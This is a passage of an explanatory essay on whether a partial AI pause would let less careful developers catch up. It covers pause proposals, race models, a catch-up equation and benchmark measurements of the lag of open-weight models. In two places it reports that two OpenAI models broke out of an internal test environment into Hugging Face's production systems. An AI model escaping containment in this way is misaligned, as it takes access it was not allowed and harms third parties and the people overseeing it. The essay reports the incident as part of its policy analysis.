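# Does a Partial AI Pause Let Less Careful Developers Catch Up?

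## Partial pauses and how AI capabilities spread

A partial pause stops or slows the development of the most capable AI models for some developers or countries while others carry on. A global pause would bind everyone. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time, released or not. Leaders are the developers and countries at the frontier, and followers are those behind it. The standard objection to a partial pause is that followers will use the time to catch up, and will handle what they build less carefully than the leaders would have. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, wrote that more time to deal with the technology would probably be a good thing, but that a slowdown that merely let the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

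Few people campaign for a partial pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical blog dialogue, pairs a supporter of a negotiated pause between the United States and China with an opponent who keeps attacking a unilateral one. It quotes the activist group Pause AI, which mainly asks for an international treaty that includes China, and the AI researcher David Krueger, who wants company leaders, then the US and Chinese governments, then the rest of the world to agree to stop if others do. Partial pauses still matter because a treaty can leave countries out and a company can stop for its own reasons. OpenAI, for example, paused model training because of a security incident in July 2026, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports.

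### Leaders and followers in December 2026

An AI model consists largely of weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. Whoever has the weights can run the model and alter it. Training, testing and running models take computing power, or compute, which comes from specialised chips in data centres. In a policy paper on American and Chinese AI in 2028, Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. Developers also make algorithmic progress, finding better methods and data that give the same capability with less compute. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's own service. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify.

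The leaders in December 2026 are three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all keep their best models closed. The followers at the centre of the dispute are Chinese companies, including Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. Both publish their models' weights. Researchers express the distance between the two groups as a lag, meaning how many months ago the frontier reached a follower's current level. *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, put the average lag of the best open-weight models at four months in May 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In October, it put their average lag in hacking skills at six to seven months.

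Which developers would need to catch up depends on which ones pause. If Anthropic paused alone, OpenAI and Google would already be at the frontier, and Anthropic expects that a pause by one lab would do little besides change which lab leads. If the US government made every American company pause, the time needed to catch up would depend on how far behind Chinese developers were.

### What a pause can stop

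A developer can stop training larger models, stop releasing them, or stop using them to speed up its own research. If all the leaders stop training, the frontier stops advancing, but the models they already sell usually stay on the market. The supporter in the Astral Codex Ten dialogue, for instance, would let both countries keep running current chatbots. Followers could therefore keep studying and copying those models.

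Withholding releases has nearly the opposite effect. A company can keep advancing the frontier internally while outsiders see less of its progress. The essay *America First*, which appeared in the summer of 2026, raises the possibility that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly and still preserve their lead. Such a policy would not remove the danger from unreleased models. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the more capable of the two was an unreleased research system.

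Restricting the use of AI in AI research is a newer idea, and it matters more now that models do much of the work of building their successors. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose proposal Willison (2026) reposted in June, suggested that the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier research while everyone else gets access to it. Howard, who does not want a slowdown himself, thought that the frontier would then by definition not advance. This doesn't seem to follow, because a rival could use the model to build a better one. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, instead proposed running frontier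 research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that labs use for it, while they continue to deploy AI.

### The argument that a partial pause backfires

The objection runs in four steps, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Followers keep moving while the leaders stand still. Chip counts and the record of export controls indicate how much followers can do with their own compute. Histories of copied breakthroughs indicate how far they have relied on other people's ideas.
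2. They can close the gap within the length of the pause. What matters here is the catch-up time, meaning how long a follower will need to reach today's frontier. Benchmark comparisons supply the starting distance, while training experiments and security assessments bear on how much copying or theft could shorten the journey.
3. They take fewer precautions than the leaders. The evidence comes from tests of what their models can do that is dangerous, and of how well their safeguards hold.
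4. So the pause leaves the most capable systems in worse hands. Formal models of races, the record of pauses in AI and in other fields, and published estimates all address this outcome.

The third step compares two groups, so the leaders' conduct matters too, and the Hugging Face breach happened at a leader. The fourth step also doesn't establish that the pause was a mistake. Even if a less careful developer ends up ahead, the delay may have benefited the world, and the leaders might have caused a disaster themselves had they kept going. A 2023 essay in Time made this point with the image of a crowd on thin ice and riches on the far shore. One person reasons that sprinting could break the ice and drown everybody, but that Bob might sprint anyway and would do it less carefully. According to the essay, moving slowly could be the best course even for a single developer, depending largely on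 how much safety a slower pace adds, whether coming second means a small loss or a major disaster, and how much the danger grows when another party speeds up.

### How capabilities reach a follower

A follower can do its own research without relying on a leader. Its staff can devise methods, gather data and train models on the compute they have. *America First* credits Chinese labs with several techniques that have since become central to American models, so ideas travel in both directions.

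Spillover is knowledge that reaches a follower from a leader's publications, products or staff. A published method lets the follower skip the failed experiments that led to it. A product on sale shows that something can be done, even if its maker never explains how. Employees who change jobs take what they know with them.

An open-weight release gives others the model itself. Moonshot released Kimi K3 this way in the summer of 2026, and no developer can recall weights that others have downloaded. Since the leaders keep their best models closed, open-weight releases mainly spread capabilities from the Chinese followers to everyone further behind, including people who could never afford to train a large model.

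Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer that is behind sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. According to The Decoder, Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing this to American models through thousands of fake accounts.

Thieves can steal a leading developer's weights or its secret methods. Stolen weights give them the finished model at once, possibly one the developer never released. Parrack considers the American lead illusory as long as China could wipe out much or all of it overnight by distilling models, stealing weights or copying secrets.

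A pause by the leader affects these routes differently. The follower's own research continues. Theft and distillation can also continue, because the leader's existing models are still worth copying and remain exposed throughout the pause. Spillover dwindles because new papers stop appearing, though the old ones still circulate. Copying can bring a follower up to the point where the leader stopped. To go further, the follower has to do new research itself, although a stolen or distilled model that can write code and run experiments would help with that too.

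The central unknown is therefore how fast a follower moves without a leader. A follower's independent pace is the share of its usual speed that it would keep with no leader to learn from. A follower that is four months behind and normally advances as fast as the leader did would reach the halted frontier in four months if its independent pace were one, and in eight months if it were one half. This share may also shrink as the follower gets closer to the frontier, because it has less left to copy.

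*America First* sees hope in this dependence, because if Chinese progress mostly tracks American progress, slowing American models alone might slow both countries without a treaty. It concedes that this is speculation with little empirical grounding, and calls for measuring how much of each non-American release derives from the public capabilities of American models.

### From a six-month pause to "pacing"

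In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling on all AI labs worldwide to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Work on existing systems could continue. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one. They also wanted the pause to be verifiable but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, did not explain how verification would work. Signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio (The Decoder, *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio*). The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and no leading company adopted the moratorium. In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific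 consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support (*What open letters have been written about AI safety?*).

In 2026 the calls came from inside the companies. Anthropic said in its June essay that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of several AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

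The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on the technical means and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" AI development as it becomes automated. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Experts told Nolan that a company that slowed down alone would risk ceding ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs wanted a government-backed body to check that everyone had slowed at once. OpenAI endorsed the effort in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The AI Daily Brief collected complaints from critics, who thought the effort was naive about China and that the industry was asking the government to stop work it could stop itself.

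On September 12, Amodei moved from preparing the tools to asking for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) used "pacing" to mean that companies should take adequate time to align and safeguard their models and let outside evaluators confirm this, without halting training. He thought the 2023 proposal had "made little sense" because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. His plan starts with evaluators inside each company, then limits the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally tries to bring in authoritarian governments. Limits among the democracies alone would be a partial pause that excluded China.

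Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the call. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, replied that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, saw little difference between the two camps and said both aimed to contain China. Some Western critics also distrust talk of an AI race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used such talk to lobby for looser regulation, among other things.

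In November, Amodei disclosed a training delay at Anthropic (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*) and outlined legislation to slow frontier development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His first reason was that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first.

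## Models of a race in which the leader stops

Researchers have built mathematical models of races for dangerous technologies since at least 2013. In most of them, a competitor has to give up speed to gain safety, as a developer that pauses does. These models show when one side's caution makes its rivals more or less reckless. They leave out the copying that helps followers keep up, so estimating how long a stopped leader would stay ahead requires a different kind of model.

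### Caution that can cost the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a ceiling μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

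They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. More enmity makes a disaster more likely, and in most situations having more teams does too. Surprisingly, more information also tends to raise the risk. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1.5, their formulas give a 25% chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability, 50% if each team knows only its own, and 52% if everyone knows everything. A team that knows it is weak cuts corners to compensate, and a team that can see a rival close behind cuts corners too.

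The case in which everyone knows everything bears most directly on a partial pause. The leader there chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, because anything higher would tempt the second team to cut corners and overtake. Suppose the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5. The leader settles on a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss a leader that insists on more, but their assumptions settle what a rival would do if it could see this and respond:

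- If the leader raises its safety to 0.8, the second team can win with anything below 0.5. It prefers that to letting the leader win, which would be worth 0.4 to it. The chance of disaster rises to about 50%.
- If the leader insists on total safety, the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.7. The chance of disaster falls to about 30%.

So a little extra caution by the leader makes the outcome worse, while a lot makes it better, though the leader loses the race in both cases. The outcome improves only if the rival takes precautions whenever it can do so without losing the race. If the rival would be reckless anyway, as the usual objection to a partial pause assumes, stopping doesn't help.

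### Races that luck can decide

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the best performer always wins. In their model, two states compete for a military technology, and a parameter m, called decisiveness, sets how strongly a state's performance affects its chance of winning. A state with performance A beats a rival with performance B with probability exp(mA) / (exp(mA) + exp(mB)). If the states perform equally and one then gives up 0.2 of performance to be safer, its chance of winning drops from 50% to 45% when m is 1, and to 12% when m is 10.

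Caution therefore reduces the leader's chance of winning more when a small lead settles the race than when luck still matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness tends to rise as a technology nears completion. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb could be built, and they put speed first. If AI follows this pattern, an early pause reduces the leader's chance of winning less than a late one does.

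The model also limits the finding that information is dangerous. Public knowledge of everyone's capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in very decisive races, those with an m above about 6 in the worked example. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer because a state that can see it is far behind competes less. The worst situation is a close race in which every state can see the others' capabilities. An openly declared pause would create that situation if it lasted long enough for a rival to draw level.

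In their basic model, only the winner's precautions affect the risk of disaster. When the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, both states take fewer precautions, because each gets less of the benefit of its own. They also find that a democracy chooses a lower safety level against an autocracy that cuts corners than against another democracy. By the same logic, when one state becomes more careful, its rival should be able to become somewhat more careful too.

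### Desperate followers

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race over time in which the follower can catch up. Two states move through three levels of knowledge, and both have the same fixed chance of moving up in every period. Each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait. Deploying the most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster that hurts both sides, while a weaker version is safer. At the third level of knowledge, the risk disappears.

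In the *Safety Not Guaranteed* model, a follower that doesn't much mind losing, or whose technology is too poor to win with, deploys only after catching up, so a close race is more dangerous with this kind of follower. A follower that badly wants to win and has decent technology deploys immediately despite the risk. Catching up makes that follower more careful, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better. Whether it is bad for a careful leader to lose its lead therefore depends on how hostile and capable the follower is.

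Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the risk of doing so is below about 17%. Above about 20%, both hold back until they know more. Lowering the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. If a leader uses a pause for safety research and shares the results, a modest advance might encourage the follower to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back.

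In this model, a state that waits keeps learning at its usual rate, so it is more like a company that withholds its AI models than one that stops training them. A leader that stopped learning would give the follower more time to catch up and would lose its own chance of reaching the safe third level first.

### Leaders that stop of their own accord

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when a profit-seeking firm would pause if no government made it. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. The danger depends on how far the most capable firm has gone past the level that this knowledge makes safe, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. If the danger is great enough, the leading firm races to a chosen distance past the safe level, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The follower races until it draws level,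 and then both hold back unless they are already too far past the safe level.

When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium among the strategies the paper focuses on. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms may race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects the other to do. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

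In this model, a follower does no harm by catching up. That result depends on two assumptions that opponents of a partial pause would dispute: that a given level of capability is equally dangerous whoever has it, and that the follower loses as much from a disaster as the leader does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly models two states choosing between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and allows for the possibility that the harm from winning outweighs the benefit. A state that believed this would have much less reason to fear falling behind.

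### A simple model of catching up

None of these models gives a catch-up time for a follower that learns from the leader. The model below, an illustration made for this text with round numbers, does give one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same basic equation in a much fuller model.

If capability is measured in months of frontier progress, the leader moves at speed 1. A follower G months behind moves at speed i + kG, where i is the pace of its own research and kG is what it gains from copying, which is larger when there is more left to copy. While neither pauses, the gap changes by 1 − i − kG each month. It settles at (1 − i)/k, where copying makes up for the follower's slower research and both move at the same speed.

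Now the leader stops. The gap shrinks by i + kG a month, so after t months it is (exp(−kt) − i)/k. It reaches zero after

T = ln(1/i)/k

months, where ln is the natural logarithm. After that the follower has nothing to copy and moves at speed i.

Suppose the steady gap is four months, about the average that Epoch AI reported for open-weight models in May 2026. The table shows the results for three values of i, counting six weeks as a month and a half. The last column assumes that the leader restarts at its old speed after the twelve-month stop and copies nothing from the follower.

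| Independent pace (i) | Copying rate (k) | Catch-up time | Lead lost in a six-week stop | Follower's lead after a twelve-month stop | Time for the old leader to draw level again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 4.5 months | 1.4 months | 6.0 months | 30 months |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 5.5 months | 1.4 months | 3.2 months | 6.5 months |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.0 months | 1.3 months | 0.8 months | 1 month |

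A short stop reduces the lead by about the same amount whatever the independent pace is. In all three cases, the follower is moving at speed 1 when the leader stops, and six weeks is too short for it to run out of things to copy. A six-week stop reduces the lead by between 1.3 and 1.5 months. The leader regains some of this after restarting, because a narrower gap leaves the follower less to copy. Regaining half of the loss takes about three and a half months if i is 0.2 and about fourteen months if i is 0.8.

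The outcome of a long stop depends on the follower's independent pace, i. After a one-year stop, a follower with i = 0.8 is six months ahead and nearly as fast as the old leader, which would need two and a half years to catch up. A follower with i = 0.2 has barely passed the point where the leader stopped, and it loses its lead within about a month of the restart.

The leader's existing models also help followers more the more they depend on them. With nothing to copy, the three followers would need 5, 8 and 20 months to cover the four-month gap. Copying saves the most independent follower about two weeks and the least independent one a year.

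The same equation also applies to a leader that slows down instead of stopping. If the leader moves at speed v, the gap settles at (v − i)/k, so the follower never overtakes as long as v is at least i. Gan proves this as a general result. At half speed, the leader in the example keeps a lead of at least 1.5 months over a follower with i = 0.2. A follower with i = 0.8 would pass it after about ten months.

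### How large is the independent pace?

No one seems to have measured independent pace directly, but it can be inferred in the model from the ratio of catch-up time to the usual gap, which depends only on i. The ratio is about 1.1 if i is 0.8 and about 2 if i is 0.2. So anyone who believes that a follower would take much longer than its current lag to catch up must also believe that it relies heavily on the leader.

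Gan infers this from a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about twelve months. Both figures come from *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project's proposals for slowing American developers. Copying would have to supply 94% of the follower's progress if the lead is four months, 80% if it is six, and 58% if it is eight. Those shares correspond to an independent pace of roughly 0.06, 0.2 and 0.4. They are no more reliable than the twelve-month figure, which is a judgement rather than a measurement.

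Forecasts made while the leaders are still developing models also don't show how quickly others would catch up if the leaders stopped. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) estimated that the best Chinese model was about five months behind the US frontier in July, but forecast that Chinese developers would take roughly nine to eleven months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That forecast extends trends from a period in which Chinese developers could learn from American models, so it can't separate the progress they made through their own research from the progress they made by copying.

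*America First* calls for measuring the share of each foreign release that derives from American models. That would help, but it would probably understate how fast foreign developers could progress on their own. A developer that copies because it is cheap might have found another way, more slowly, if it had to. The effect of a pause depends on how much progress the follower would lose without the leader, which may be less than the amount it now copies.

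### What the simple model leaves out

The independent pace is constant in the simple model, but it would probably change during a long stop, partly because compute would grow. Gan assumes that each side's compute doubles every six months, which doubles its research capacity every year, so the follower's own research speeds up while the leader is stopped. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch up. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, even if it copied nothing.

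AI that speeds up research pushes in the same direction. In Gan's model, a given amount of compute yields ten times as much progress once AI surpasses human scientists in every field as when AI can first automate machine-learning engineering. A follower approaching the frontier would therefore gain speed from its own models but run out of things to copy. Whether it sped up or slowed down overall would depend on which effect was larger.

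Measures that slow the follower can lengthen the time it needs to catch up. In Gan's scenario, halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. These figures don't show which measure is best, because Gan does not model their cost or feasibility.

Theft would break the equation altogether, because the gap could close in a single step. The follower's independent pace would matter from then on.

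The table assumes that a leader that loses first place learns nothing from the new leader. If it copied at the same rate k as the follower had, it would catch up with the i = 0.8 follower in about 18 months instead of 30. It might catch up even sooner if the new leader published its weights.

Followers may also change their plans. A government might give its developers much more money once they had a chance of taking the lead. A company might slow down because it no longer had anyone to chase, or because it had reached a level at which it too feared a disaster, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do.

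### Being overtaken and being in danger

The catch-up model shows who is ahead but not how dangerous the race is, which Gan estimates with a fuller model. In that model, safety knowledge builds up over time, and the follower accumulates it half as fast as the leader. The model starts from a scenario in which a single developer going at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, so its results are useful mainly for comparison.

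When both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for twelve months and spends the time on safety research, the chance drops to 29%, even though the follower catches up by the end. If the leader instead stops its research and uses all its compute to serve customers, the chance is 71%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the safety research.

The drop to 29% also depends on the assumption that the danger ends as soon as either country builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, for example because that country can then protect everyone else. If the follower instead continues until it builds such AI too, and can still cause a catastrophe on the way, the chance of catastrophe is 99% without a pause and 94% with one.

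The timing of a slowdown also matters. Gan tested a limit on monthly risk that slows the leader mostly in the last and most dangerous stretch. The limit lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe if there is no follower, but it raises the overall chance from 80% to 97% if a follower is racing, because the follower catches up just when both countries' models are most dangerous.

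## Benchmark measurements of the gap

In the simple model of catching up, a follower with an independent pace of 0.5 takes about four months to close a three-month gap and more than twelve months to close a nine-month gap. Published measurements from 2026 of the gap in general capability range from under two months to ten. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests and the rules for deciding when one model has matched another.

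### How researchers compute a lag

To measure a lag, researchers take a follower's score and look up when a closed model first reached it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6 on the ECI. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released on November 13, 2025, scores slightly lower at 149.7, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five days later, scores higher at 153.5. Closed models therefore passed Kimi K2.6's level about five months before its release.

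That figure holds only for the day of release. The lag then grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model, which reduces it. If no better open-weight model had appeared by May 28, the lag would have grown to more than six months. Studies that measure the lag on release days therefore get smaller numbers than studies that average it over every day of the year.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

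A single benchmark covers few skills, and it stops distinguishing between models once the best ones get nearly everything right. As *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains, the ECI gets around this with item response theory, a statistical method for comparing people who have sat different exams. Each benchmark has a difficulty D, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%, and a slope a, which sets how steeply scores rise around that point. In the usual form of the theory, a model with capability C should score

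1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D))).

Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the scores it has collected. A model doesn't need to have taken every test, and nobody has to weight the tests by hand. The scale's units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

Anthropic uses its own version of the index, which shows how well the method can work. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has a difficulty of slightly below 130 on this index, and Claude 3 Opus has a capability just under that. The model should therefore score a little less than 50%, and its actual score is 50.4%.

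### Epoch AI's measurements

In October 2025, Epoch AI compared when closed and open-weight models had reached each level of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since January 2023. Open-weight models lagged by an average of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), which Epoch AI reported as about three months. The average gap in score was 7 points. In May 2026, Epoch AI calculated an average lag of four months by going through the year so far day by day, and the average gap in score was 8 points.

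Both studies count an open-weight model as matching a closed one even if it scores slightly lower. In the May study, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on randomly redrawn sets of benchmark scores. To count as a match, an open-weight model had to beat the older closed model in only 5% of these recalculations. If a match required a higher score, the average lag would be six months.

The gap in points also suggests that four months is a low estimate of the lag, closer to the shortest the data allow than to a best guess. Epoch AI compares 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The frontier as a whole took about seven months to gain nearly as much, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026.

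Epoch AI also found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the lag was about eight months.

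The US–China lag is longer than the open-weight lag, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason is that Epoch AI used a stricter rule for the US–China comparison, treating two models as equal only if their scores were within one point. Another is that Meta, an American company, made some of the best open-weight models in 2023 and 2024, so Chinese developers were further behind than open-weight developers in general.

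Capabilities take longer to reach people who have only an ordinary computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. These models affect how many people can use a capability more than they affect who leads AI development.

### Public and private tests

Developers can train their models on tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, or let its questions slip into the training data. Private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, make this harder. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks compared public and private ones. For each benchmark, the analysts set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after a closed model first crossed each threshold an open-weight model did.

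Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The trend over time looked much the same on both, so public benchmarks still seem to be informative about capability even though they understate the gap.

Private benchmarks may overstate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores. OpenAI also had some access to FrontierMath, a private set of hard mathematics problems, which could have raised its models' scores. But the gap in everyday work could be even larger than private benchmarks show, because developers also train on the general kinds of task these benchmarks contain.

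Exaggerated self-reporting doesn't seem to explain why followers do worse on private tests. In March 2026, SPAR, an AI safety research programme, compared companies' own scores with independent ones. The companies' scores were five percentage points higher on average, with no statistically significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

Epoch AI's test of reasoning about furniture assembly gives an intermediate lag of about seven months, similar to the one for hacking.

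### The Artificial Analysis indexes

The shortest lags come from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its Intelligence Index ranks current models using tests that change between versions. Its Progress Index puts models from different years on a common scale.

Estimates of how far Kimi K3 trails the frontier vary with the index used. In July 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Progress Index and estimated a gap of 95 days, or about three months.

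Computer tasks carried out by agents and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index's weight. Kimi K3 is strong at coding, but on FrontierMath, which counts towards the ECI, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* therefore treats the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general capability. For assessing a pause, the better index is whichever covers the abilities that make AI dangerous or speed up AI research, but neither was designed to measure them.

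Raschka's review gives the most recent figures. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, or about three months behind Kimi.

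| Tests | Follower | Period | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, near misses count | Open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 | Epoch AI |
| ECI, near misses count | Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| ECI, higher score required | Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 6 | Epoch AI |
| ECI, within one point | Chinese models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 | Epoch AI |
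| Nine public benchmarks | Open-weight models | 2026 | 4–6 | 17-benchmark analysis |
| Eight private benchmarks | Open-weight models | 2026 | 8–10 | 17-benchmark analysis |
| Intelligence Index | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 | *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* |
| Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 3, 2026 | 3.1 | Raschka |

Score gaps can make followers look even closer. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported in April that the best Chinese model was 2.7% behind the best American one. Converting that gap into months requires knowing how fast scores on the same test were rising. When progress is slow, or scores are near the test's maximum, a small difference can represent many months of work.

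### Has the gap closed?

The gap is much smaller than it was in 2023. Open-weight models took about 14 months to match GPT-4. By the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model on the ECI, and it remained so until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. o1-mini was a reasoning model, a new type of model that works through a problem at length before answering.

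In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, about four months after OpenAI released its first. The 17-benchmark analysis found that the gap was smallest around that time and has grown since. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also described a slight widening since October 2025. The evidence for this more recent widening is weak, because the two studies used different methods and the new estimate of four months lies well within the old confidence interval.

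On the Intelligence Index, the gap has narrowed. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) calculated a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, and roughly two to three and a half months for recent models. But it scored every model on today's hard tests, on which older models score so low that their ranking is unreliable. DeepSeek-V3 was also not a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1, which was, followed within a month, and Raschka puts its lag at 130 days (about 4.3 months).

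Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the gap moves in cycles. A leading company finds a new approach and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and copy it. They divided the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measured how long open-weight models took to match an early closed model from each. The time roughly halved from one era to the next:

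- In the era of early scaling, it took until July 2024, about 17 months, to match GPT-3.5 Turbo.
- In the reasoning era, it took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview.
- In the current era of agents, it took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2.

Three eras are limited evidence of a trend, and the researchers chose the models and benchmarks partly using subjective judgment. Cloutier and colleagues also report that the average time between frontier releases fell from 213 days to 120 and then to 51. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals gives between two and four releases in every era. Followers now match a given model sooner, but the leaders release about as many new models in the meantime as before.

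Forecasts that the gap will soon disappear depend on the index used. If the trends up to July 2026 continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 but never on the ECI. In *Prediction*, Dborin forecast the release of a frontier open-weight model on December 3, 2026. Raschka estimated that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind the frontier on that date.

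Point gaps also change quickly. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the best open-weight model was three points behind on the Intelligence Index on September 1. In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. Changes to the index could explain some of the difference, but new closed models also came out in between. A pause that began just after a leader's release would therefore start with a larger lead than one that began just after a follower's release.

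### From months to capability

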